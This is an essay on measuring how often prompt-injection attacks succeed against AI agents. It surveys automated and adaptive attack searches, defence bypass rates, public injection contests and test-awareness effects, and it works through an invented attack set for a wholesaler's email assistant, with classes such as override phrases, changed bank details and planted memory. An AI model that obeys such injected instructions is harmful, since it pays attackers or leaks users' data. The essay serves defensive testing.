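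Safety training caused another problem, because the attacking model sometimes refused to write an attack or wrote a text that warned the target about the injection. With GPT-5-mini, 37% of searches initially ended with an empty text. The researchers reduced this to 2%, partly by describing the work as a security assessment, but explicit refusals in the proper format rose from 10% to 21%. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect the attacking model's refusals rather than the target's defences, whereas criminals who write their own attacks would not refuse.

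An automatic search may also produce attacks that are closely fitted to one model. Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The attacks succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in between, at 7.7% for universal attacks. If a tester compares several models using attacks generated on one, the models most similar to that one will look the least safe.

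The style of the successful attacks differed too. Texts that claimed authority and told the agent to abandon its task often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 usually made use of the user's task. These were more like the tailored attacks on GitHub, while the commanding texts were more like the familiar phrases in the web scan. A set of commanding templates may therefore represent many of the attacks attempted on a capable agent but few of those that succeed.

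The experiment included no human attackers, so these results don't show how well an automatic search imitates people. The success rates of the replayed web and GitHub attacks can't serve as a comparison, because the models, tasks and attacker goals were all different.

A fair comparison would resemble the one Andrews and colleagues made with mutants. For each real attack, testers would create a template version and a machine-generated version with the same goal and entry point, then run all three on the same agents. If the artificial attacks succeeded about as often as the real ones, testers could use them to estimate how often real attacks succeed. If only the ranking of the agents matched, testers could still use the artificial attacks to choose between agents. Testers could reasonably start with the GitHub attacks, counting the repeated post once.

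### Simulated and live environments

A realistic attack can still give a misleading result if the environment is artificial. AgentDojo's inboxes and bank accounts are simulated, which makes the tests safe, cheap and easy to repeat. Live tools differ from simulated ones in ways that could raise or lower the attack's success rate.

A simulation can differ from a live product in how content reaches the model. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, models followed web injections more often in plain text than in HTML, so a simulation that gives the agent plain text would overestimate the risk for a browser agent that reads HTML, even with the same attacks. If a live product removes hidden comments and the simulation doesn't, the simulation will also show a danger that the product's users don't face.

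The tools can also be unrealistic. One benchmark automatically gave agents the attacker's tools, and when Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected only that feature, most of the attacks that had succeeded failed.

Simulations can also underestimate the risk. A simulated inbox may contain a dozen short emails, whereas a real one may hold years of correspondence that an attacker can refer to, imitate or reply to. The attacker may also get more than one chance, because a real agent returns to the same inbox every day. A benchmark that resets the environment after each task leaves out anything that builds up over time.

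Testers also have to decide what the simulated attacker knows. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's design, including its tools and the format of its prompts. For single-task attacks, the attacker also knows the user's exact request and details such as file names. Few outsiders would know all this about a private assistant. Knowing the request seems to have mattered little in their experiment, since universal attacks, which don't depend on it, did as well on average as single-task ones. In the WASP tests, by contrast, attacks diverted Claude less often when the attacker didn't know the request. This may be because universal TAP searches for wording that works across many requests, while WASP's attackers had no such search to help them.

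The most direct way to measure the effect of a simulation is to run the same attacks in a simulated and a live environment. A company could create a live email account with invented data, send the attacks from an outside address, and direct any stolen information to a server it controls. It would then compare the results with those from a simulated inbox containing the same messages. A spam filter might remove some attacks before they reach the live agent, so the company should record how many arrive as well as how many succeed. If 40% arrive and 10% of those succeed, the success rate per attempt is 4%, while a simulation that delivers every attack would give 10%. Live services also change without notice, so a result may not be repeatable a few months later.

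### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Invented names, placeholder addresses or an almost empty inbox could give the test away. Researchers have seen models write in their reasoning that they might be in a test, but most of this evidence comes from alignment tests, which examine whether a model misbehaves of its own accord. It shows that models can recognise a test, but not how doing so affects their response to an attacker's instructions.

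The possible distortion is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, and b the share of real attacks in which it does. If attacks succeed with probability s when the agent is suspicious and n when it isn't, then

test rate − real rate = (a − b) · (s − n)

Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 60% of test runs and 10% of real attacks, and that attacks succeed 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 9% when it isn't. The measured success rate will be 4.2%, about half the real rate of 8.2%. Testing could also overstate the real rate, because an agent that believes the money is imaginary may see no harm in sending it.

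When an agent suspects it is being tested, testers should check whether the suspicion comes from features that only the test has, because only then does it make the test misleading. A crude injection looks suspicious wherever it appears, and an agent that thinks "this may be a test of whether I follow hidden instructions" might think the same about a real attack. That suspicion would protect users too.

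A tester can check whether the test's surroundings affect the success rate by keeping the attacks the same and changing only the surroundings, for example by replacing placeholder addresses with realistic ones and filling the inbox with ordinary messages. If the success rate changes, the cause may be the extra text rather than a change in how much the agent suspects a test. Reading the agent's reasoning can help explain the change, but a model may suspect a test without writing this down, so counting explicit remarks could miss some affected runs.

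## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Attackers choose the kind of attack and where to place it, and they can change both after every fix. Software faults don't adapt in this way. If engineers add a backup component that copes well with missing function calls, programmers don't start making other mistakes to get around it. Fault researchers can therefore change a system, measure how well the new version handles each class of fault, and apply the old field weights to the results. The mix of faults drifts as software changes, but nobody changes it deliberately to defeat a defence.

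If evaluators change an agent's defences and measure the new success rate for each class of attack but keep the old weights, they are assuming that the mix of attacks will stay the same. With the email company's filter, crude attacks succeed 0.04% of the time and tailored ones 48%. If 5% of attempts are tailored, the filter cuts the overall success rate from 4.9% to 2.4%. But if attackers respond by tailoring just over 10% of their attempts, the rate returns to 4.9%, and at 20% it reaches 9.6%, four times the forecast of 2.4%. The filter would still be useful, because without it 13.6% of attempts in that last mix would succeed.

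Publishing an attack set weakens the assumption further. Defenders can train a model or a filter on the published attacks, and a good score then partly reflects that training. Attackers can read the same set and try something else. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, followed under 5% of the attacks in existing benchmarks such as AgentDojo, but 32% of attacks people wrote for a competition.

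That competition had two phases, and in the second the organisers blocked paraphrases of attacks from the first. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) used the data to test whether a detector trained on old attacks recognises new ones. The detector predicted which emails would make the assistant call its email tool, and was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. It scored 0.527 when the emails were split at random into training and test sets, but 0.077 when it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. With the best possible threshold for the second phase it scored 0.137, only slightly above the 0.12 or so that flagging every email would have scored. Some of the drop may come from changes to the assistant's instructions and input cleaning between phases, since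 the same email could have a different effect in each.

### Twelve defences against attacks made for them

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. All the attacks followed the same loop: propose a text, score what the system does with it, keep the most promising texts, and use them to propose the next. The researchers ran the loop with three kinds of automatic search and with human contestants. The table gives results from the automatic search on AgentDojo:

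| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
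| MELON | Compares runs with and without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for Meta SecAlign.

These figures show that a persistent attacker can find successful attacks, but not how much work it takes. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and say they did not aim to measure how hard each defence is to break. When they attacked the classifiers, the search also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which few real attackers would see. The MELON result suggests that keeping a defence secret helps only a little, since the attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without being told about the defence.

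The human contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat every challenge. In a comparison on a subset of the challenges, the automatic search succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively in 100%. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical contestant did better than the program.

### Later tests

Other researchers have confirmed that defences do worse against adaptive attacks, although the drop is often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a 2026 paper, compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over the defences, the adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Geng and colleagues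 also built an attack that revises its text based on how the defence reacted, and it got past many of the defences they tried.

Defences outside the model may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks in total. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter suits secrets because code can search a reply for a known string, but a rule that recognises a payment the user didn't want is much harder to write. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an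 agent's actions, but leaves open whether they can withstand a strong adaptive attack.

The strongest qualification is that automatic attacks can do poorly against better models. The search that Hofer and colleagues ran against GPT-5 succeeded in about 5% of attempts. But a low success rate can also mean that the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026) tried a published adaptive attack method on its own defence, which trains the model to resist attacks. For most combinations of model and defence, no attack ever earned a reward, so the method had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves these runs out of its results because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it claims protection only against fixed attacks.

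In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a stronger attacker could still beat recent models. They ran 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and rankings of their best attempts and could query the target 320 times per scenario. Against Gemini 4 Argon, a recent Google model and the most robust they tested, the agents succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios. The attacker's goal in each scenario was an unrelated and usually harmless action, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, because the researchers wanted to know whether the model follows a stranger's instructions at all. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model. The 34% therefore measures how well the model separates instructions from data, and is a poor estimate of how often an attacker could rob someone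 using the finished product.

### Two public competitions

LLMail-Inject was a contest to hijack a simulated email assistant. Contestants wrote an email, and they won if the assistant retrieved it, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant then sent a specified message to a specified address. The organisers explained how each defence worked, reported after every attempt which of these steps had succeeded, and imposed no penalty for failure. Teams could win cash prizes for solving hard levels and for solving them early.

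The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, in March and April 2025, and received another 90,916 submissions. In all, 839 people took part and produced 208,095 unique texts.

In the first phase, about 3,000 submissions (0.8%) succeeded completely. In about 21,400 others, the assistant did exactly what the attacker wanted, but a defence flagged the email. The defences therefore caught about 88% of the emails that worked on the model. Emails that got past the defences were also less likely to trigger the email tool (4%, compared with 19% of flagged emails).

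Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to measure how hard a level is by the share of teams that ever solved it, among those that tried. They argue that the share of successful submissions is a bad measure because a team may need hundreds of attempts to solve one level and then reuse the solution on the next, which makes the second level look easy. In the most complex email scenario, the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant in that scenario, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined.

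Teams that succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the classifier and 506 against the judge. These averages exclude teams that gave up, so they understate the effort required. In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini, but a similar combination also flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary emails from the energy company Enron.

The other contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered a wider range of agents. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with a prize fund of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The contest's 41 scenarios involved agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In each one, the agent was partway through a task, and the contestant filled in a marked piece of outside content, such as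 the body of an email. To win, the contestant usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of these attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The website hid the models' names, so participants couldn't single out a well-known one. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held six rounds of the contest by August 2026 and then set up a bug bounty for agents running in the software that customers use.

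Kurakin and colleagues note that less than 1% of attacks carried over from the arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the arena's attacks are a fixed set once the contest is over, and Gemini 4 Argon was among the models that the researchers' own attacker beat in a third of scenarios.

### Whom the contestants represent

Contestants and criminals have different incentives. Contestants can win a prize without harming anyone or risking prosecution, and LLMail-Inject gave them a reason to work on the hardest levels. Criminals have to turn a success into money and will usually prefer the easiest victim. Some LLMail-Inject submissions were harmless texts that contestants sent to see how the defences reacted. The proportions in a competition set are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of attack is in the real world, even if the individual attacks are realistic.

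The results also depend on a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those groups each came from a single contestant. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If the contestant behind it hadn't entered, several models might have looked safer.

Contestants in the arena could read the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection. They are right about the attacker's access, but a more skilled or more patient attacker with the same access could succeed more often.

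The real-world attackers most like contestants are probably capable ones who can practise. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent, set up an account with invented data and try attacks on it in private. The people who named a GitHub project's own tools in their injections had at least studied their target. Most injections found on the web use stock phrases, and the people who wrote them have little in common with a contestant who makes 500 attempts at one level.

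An average success rate can understate the risk from an attacker who practises first. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who has found a working attack in private may then need only one or two live attempts, even though the success rate over all attempts is 0.5%.

### A 1% chance, repeated 100 times

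Suppose that a tester tries 100 scenarios 100 times each, and 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The success rate is 1%, but this could describe two very different agents. The first has a 1% chance of failing on every attempt, whatever the scenario. An attacker who makes k independent attempts on it will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

which is 63% for k = 100. The second agent follows the attacker every time in one scenario and never in the other 99. An attacker who faces a randomly chosen scenario has a 1% chance of success, and it stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. Most agents will fall somewhere in between:

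| How the 1% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One scenario in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One scenario in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If each attempt in scenario s succeeds independently with probability pₛ, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pₛ)ᵏ. For a given average pₛ, the average of this probability over all scenarios is highest when the scenarios are equally vulnerable.

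Published figures suggest that repeated attack attempts don't have equal and independent chances of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the chances were equal and independent, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. So some cases must have been much harder than others, or repeated attempts on the same case must have tended to fail together.

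The arena results for the same model support the same conclusion. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario, and 0.5% succeeded. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and contestants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have beaten about 80% of the 37 scenarios in the main results, but they beat 13 (35%). Uneven effort could explain some of the gap, since contestants could ignore scenarios.

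To tell the two agents apart, a tester has to try each scenario more than once and record which scenario each attempt belongs to. Even two attempts per scenario help, because both will succeed in about one scenario in 10,000 for the first agent and one in 100 for the second. The tester should also record the attack text, because repeating one text measures the model's randomness, while trying new texts measures how many different attacks work. The tester can then plot the results as a curve. *CoER* (2026), for instance, reports the share of 1,187 cases broken by any of the first k attacks.

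The order of attempts and what the attacker saw between them also matter, because an adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent. If the chance of success in each scenario were constant, new successes would become rarer, since the easy scenarios tend to be broken first. The agents that attacked Gemini 4 Argon broke 13 scenarios within 150 queries. With constant chances, we would expect them to break at most about 28 within 320 queries, but they broke 34. The agents may have been learning, although with numbers this small it could also be luck.

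### The strongest attacker or the usual one

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows its design and has ample computing power. They borrow this standard from computer security, where a system counts as secure only if capable people have tried hard to break it and failed. Once an expert has spent weeks finding an attack, others can copy it in minutes. Even if the strongest attacker fails, they say, the test does not prove that the defence is secure.

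The case for testing against today's attackers is that most of them are crude, and that worst-case results give little help with ordinary choices. In the email company's example, the filter halves the number of successful attacks per month with the current mix of attackers. It would look worthless in a worst-case test, where an expert gets past it every time. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that detectors can be useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

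The two sides disagree mainly about how soon capable attackers will appear and how much their attacks will cost. The evidence on cost is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open, reproducible adaptive attack tool, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's other defences switched on. Their own attacker succeeded in 6 with 25 queries per scenario, which is not clearly better. But it became much stronger when they gave it a better model, so anyone may soon be able to run skilled attacks by paying for a better model.

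A company can use different tests for different decisions. Expected-case tests suit decisions that it can reverse and whose losses add up over many small events, such as how much to set aside for fraud next quarter or whether a filter is worth its false alarms. Worst-case tests suit decisions where one successful attack would be intolerable or a mistake would be hard to undo, such as whether an agent may delete backups or make large payments without approval. Any claim that a defence is secure should also rest on worst-case tests.

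In a public challenge in 2026, people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to extract a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. If future attackers resemble those contestants and attempts are independent, each attempt probably has less than a 0.05% chance of succeeding. This is reassuring about routine losses, but Willison (2026), who wrote about the challenge, still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because an attacker with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

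### Effort as a variable

Testers can avoid choosing a single attacker by reporting success at several levels of effort. Kurakin and colleagues varied both the model that wrote the attacks and the number of queries it could make. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
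|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

A tester who used only the weaker attackers would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was immune. The choice of attacker hardly matters for Kimi K3, an open model, because even the weakest attacker nearly always succeeds.

An attacker's effort also includes learning from earlier attacks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios without stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save what had worked in one scenario and use it in later ones. Real attackers remember what worked, so a benchmark that clears the attacker's memory before each case would miss this improvement.

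Attackers' effort can be compared only between tests that are otherwise alike. When the open model GLM-5.3 wrote the attacks, they succeeded against the same Gemini 3.6 Flash in 89% of the harmless-action scenarios within 150 queries, but in only 7.5% of the AgentDojo scenarios. The AgentDojo test allowed fewer queries, had harmful goals and left Google's other defences on, and the researchers did not measure how much each difference contributed. A report should therefore give the number of attempts, the attacker's model or skill, what the attacker knew and saw, and which defences were active. Some developers already publish part of this. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 gives separate results for different types of agent. In coding, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without the extra safeguards and 2.09% with them.

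A curve of success against effort can also serve both kinds of decision. The far end approximates the worst case, and an average along the curve, weighted by how hard attackers try, gives the expected case. Take the figures for Opus 4.5, and suppose that 95% of attackers try once, 4% try ten times and 1% try 100 times. The share who succeed is then

0.95 × 4.7% + 0.04 × 33.6% + 0.01 × 63% = 6.4%

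If better tools changed those shares to 50%, 30% and 20%, the result would be 25%, with no change in the agent. The shares are invented, and nobody has published how many times real attackers try. But a company that has measured the curve, rather than only a single rate, doesn't have to rerun the test to update its forecast when attackers start trying harder.

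## Building an attack set for one agent and checking its forecasts

Suppose a wholesaler wants an email assistant to handle its accounts mailbox. The assistant would read messages, send replies, and pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval, saving $10,000 a month in staff time. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps would be the same for a real agent.

### The decision, the entry points and the ordinary work

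The company has to decide whether to run the assistant for the next three months. It can switch the assistant off at any time, and its losses would come from many fairly small incidents, so it needs to estimate the expected loss per month.

The population is every hostile message that reaches this mailbox during the three months. Outsiders can write an email's body and attachments, and through either they may get text into the assistant's stored memory. The tester leaves out the descriptions of the assistant's tools, because the company supplies them and outsiders can't write them.

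The tester also lists what staff ask the assistant to do. For example, 70% of requests might be for summaries, 20% for replies and 10% for payments. An attack's success rate depends on which request the assistant is handling when it reads the attack. In March 2026, OpenAI described an email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. If users made such a request for one in 20 of the hostile emails, and the attack failed with all other requests, its success rate in use would be 2.5%. The tester should therefore pair each attack with the tasks that staff request for that kind of message, in realistic proportions.

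Real past messages and requests make a test more realistic than invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), tested new OpenAI models by taking ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. When asked to judge whether each conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs from every conventional test. The wholesaler could similarly fill its test mailbox with past correspondence, changing the names and account numbers.

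Tools are harder to imitate. In an experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge that saw a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge made the mistake 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the wholesaler, this suggests recording the bank's real confirmations and error messages and using them in the simulated payment tool.

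### Five classes of attack

The tester divides the attacks so that those within a class work in a similar way and cost about the same when they succeed. The nine dimensions help here, because they separate attacks that different defences stop. The wholesaler uses five classes:

- **Mass-mailed override:** a stock phrase tells any AI to drop its task and do something else, such as forward a message.
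- **Unrequested payment:** an email asks for a payment when the user wanted only a summary or a reply.
- **Data theft:** an email leads the assistant to include confidential prices or correspondence in a reply.
- **Changed bank details:** an invoice that the user wants to pay carries the attacker's account number and a plausible explanation.
- **Planted memory:** a message gets the assistant to store a false account number for a supplier, which affects later payments.

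Each class needs a field weight and a loss. The wholesaler states the weights as attempts per month, because shares have to add up to 100%, which makes it awkward to give each class its own range:

| Class | Attempts per month: low | Central | High | Loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mailed override | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | $20 |
| Unrequested payment | 10 | 40 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Data theft | 10 | 30 | 90 | $1,500 |
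| Changed bank details | 5 | 20 | 60 | $4,000 |
| Planted memory | 1 | 10 | 40 | $8,000 |

A real company could take the low figures from its mail filter's logs, which miss attacks that the filter doesn't recognise. It would set the high figures by judgement, perhaps informed by how often it receives ordinary invoice fraud. The ranges are widest for the rare classes because there is the least evidence about them.

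The tester then fills each class with attacks that differ in wording, length, pretext and author, including replayed real attacks where any exist. Someone has to check that each attack belongs in its class. If correctly labelled changed-details attacks succeed 10% of the time, but a fifth of the texts in that class are mislabelled stock phrases that never work, the measured success rate will be 8%. Chang and colleagues label attacks using fixed rules together with a language model, and compare those labels with ones people assigned. The wholesaler could do the same with a sample from each class, and rewrite or move any attack on which the labels disagree.

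### How many trials each class needs

If 40 trials produce no successful attack, the true success rate may still be as high as about 7%. This is the rate at which 40 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

For larger samples, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. With no successes in 300 trials, the limit is 1%.

Published tests are often about this size. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic tried 123 injection cases on its browser agent, and they succeeded 23.6% of the time without safety mitigations and 11.2% with them. If each case is an independent trial, the 95% confidence intervals are about 17% to 32% and 7% to 18%. The mitigations very probably helped, particularly if both tests used the same cases, but the remaining risk is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

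The same limit can imply very different losses. In the wholesaler's case, a 7.2% success rate would cost about $1,300 a month for mass-mailed overrides and $5,800 for planted memory, although the company expects 90 times as many attempts of the first kind. To work out how many trials without a success would keep a class below a tolerable loss, the tester can use

trials needed ≈ 3 × attempts per month × loss per success / tolerable monthly loss

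With a tolerable loss of $1,000 a month, this gives 54 trials for mass-mailed overrides and 240 for changed bank details.

If some attacks are likely to succeed, the aim is instead to estimate the total loss as precisely as possible with the trials available. The best allocation makes the number of trials in class i proportional to

Aᵢ · Lᵢ · √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where Aᵢ is the number of attempts per month, Lᵢ the loss per success and pᵢ the success rate. The square root measures how much the outcome varies from one trial to the next. The tester doesn't know pᵢ yet, so a small pilot supplies a rough value. For 1,000 trials:

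| Class | Monthly loss if every attempt succeeded | Success rate in pilot | Trials in proportion to attempts | Trials planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mailed override | $18,000 | 1% | 900 | 100 |
| Unrequested payment | $80,000 | 2% | 40 | 160 |
| Data theft | $45,000 | 5% | 30 | 140 |
| Changed bank details | $80,000 | 10% | 20 | 350 |
| Planted memory | $80,000 | 5% | 10 | 250 |

The formula alone would give mass-mailed overrides only 28 trials. The tester raises this to 100, because a wrong guess about the most common class could have serious consequences, and uses the formula to divide the other 900 trials among the other classes.

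If the pilot rates are right, the planned allocation will estimate the monthly loss with a standard error of about $2,100. Allocating trials in proportion to attempts would raise the standard error to $8,100, and the tester would need about 15,000 trials to bring it back down to $2,100. Giving every class 200 trials would result in a standard error of $2,400, so a tester with no pilot can divide the trials equally and get nearly the same precision as the planned allocation, and much better precision than from copying the field frequencies.

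These calculations treat the trials as independent. If 400 trials consist of 20 texts run 20 times each, and each text either always works or never does, the tester has an effective sample of 20. Seeing zero successes would then be compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. Testing more texts with fewer repeats usually gives the tester more information.

### Results over a range of weights and effort

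The wholesaler tests two levels of attacker effort. Unrevised attacks go to the assistant as first written. For revised attacks, an attacking model may revise its text up to 20 times while testing it on a private copy of the assistant, then sends the best version once to a fresh copy. Revised attacks take much longer to run, so each of the four targeted classes gets only 40 of these trials. In the memory class, each trial includes the later payment request.

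| Class | Unrevised attacks that succeeded | Revised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mailed override | 1 of 100 (1%) | Not tested |
| Unrequested payment | 0 of 160 (0%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Data theft | 7 of 140 (5%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Changed bank details | 28 of 350 (8%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Planted memory | 10 of 250 (4%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Of the 1,000 unrevised attacks, 46 (4.6%) succeeded. That percentage mostly reflects how the tester divided the trials, so the company shouldn't publish it as the assistant's attack success rate. With the central weights, the rate is 1.25%.

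The next table gives the expected monthly loss for all three sets of weights and for different shares of targeted attackers who revise their attacks first:

| Attackers who revise first | Low weights | Central weights | High weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,790 | $12,030 | $39,050 |
| One in ten | $3,810 | $16,720 | $54,200 |
| All | $12,970 | $58,930 | $190,550 |

Only two of the nine estimates are below the $10,000 that the assistant would save. The $12,030 estimate has a random error of about $3,400 either way, which is small compared with the range across the top row. Running more trials would not narrow that range. The company would learn more by spending the money on logging and classifying the hostile mail it receives.

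The breakdown by class also shows what to fix. With central weights and unrevised attacks, changed bank details and planted memory cause 80% of the loss. The wholesaler therefore adds a rule in ordinary code: the assistant can pay only an account already in the supplier records, and a member of staff has to phone the supplier before changing a record. In a repeat of the test, no attack in any of the three payment classes succeeds. That leaves mass-mailed overrides and data theft:

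| Attackers who revise first | Low weights | Central weights | High weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $870 | $2,430 | $7,050 |
| One in ten | $1,020 | $2,880 | $8,400 |
| All | $2,370 | $6,930 | $20,550 |

Eight of the nine estimates are now below $10,000. The exception assumes 90 skilled attempts at data theft a month. With the other weights at their central values, the loss would reach $10,000 only at 44 such attempts a month, even if every attacker revised first. The company could therefore launch the assistant and reconsider if its logs show that many.

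The second table assigns no cost to the payment classes, which the trials alone can't justify. Even if none of 40 revised attacks with changed bank details succeeded, the loss could still be $5,800 a month with central weights and $17,300 with high ones. The rule itself is better evidence, because a programmer can read the code and check that no payment avoids it. The rule also gives attackers a reason to target the supplier records or the person who makes the phone calls, so the next version of the attack set needs a class for those attacks.

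### A security test that nobody checked against use

All these estimates assume that attacks succeed as often in real use as in the test. A test can be large, expensive and influential even though no one has measured how well its scores match what happens in use (its predictive validity).

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. These programs watch a computer network for signs of attack. Real traffic would have exposed private data, so the laboratory simulated an air force base's network and generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks. *Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, the evaluators' own account (2000), calls such evaluations essential for research. Eight organisations entered 18 systems in the 1999 round, which had 201 attacks of 58 types.

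The evaluators reported that their artificial traffic was similar to that of real bases. But McHugh pointed out in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that they published no evidence that a detector would raise false alarms as often on this traffic as on real traffic, and apparently ran no pilot study to find out. The traffic also seemed too light. McHugh estimated that it averaged a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second.

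The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, 34 break-ins from outside, 99 attempts to disable a service and 64 probes for weaknesses, but probes were by far the most common kind in real reports. McHugh therefore doubted that an overall detection rate based on this mix would reflect performance in the field. Lincoln Laboratory played down that rate at a 1999 meeting, but McHugh writes that DARPA clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems. Most of the attacks also targeted a few machines, so an entrant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

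McHugh considered the ordinary traffic the crucial weakness, because attacks are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose a detector makes a million decisions, 20 of which concern real intrusions. Even if it catches all 20, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Unrealistically tidy traffic could cause a modest error in that rate and make an unusable detector look practical. The same applies to an injection filter that a company tests on invented emails.

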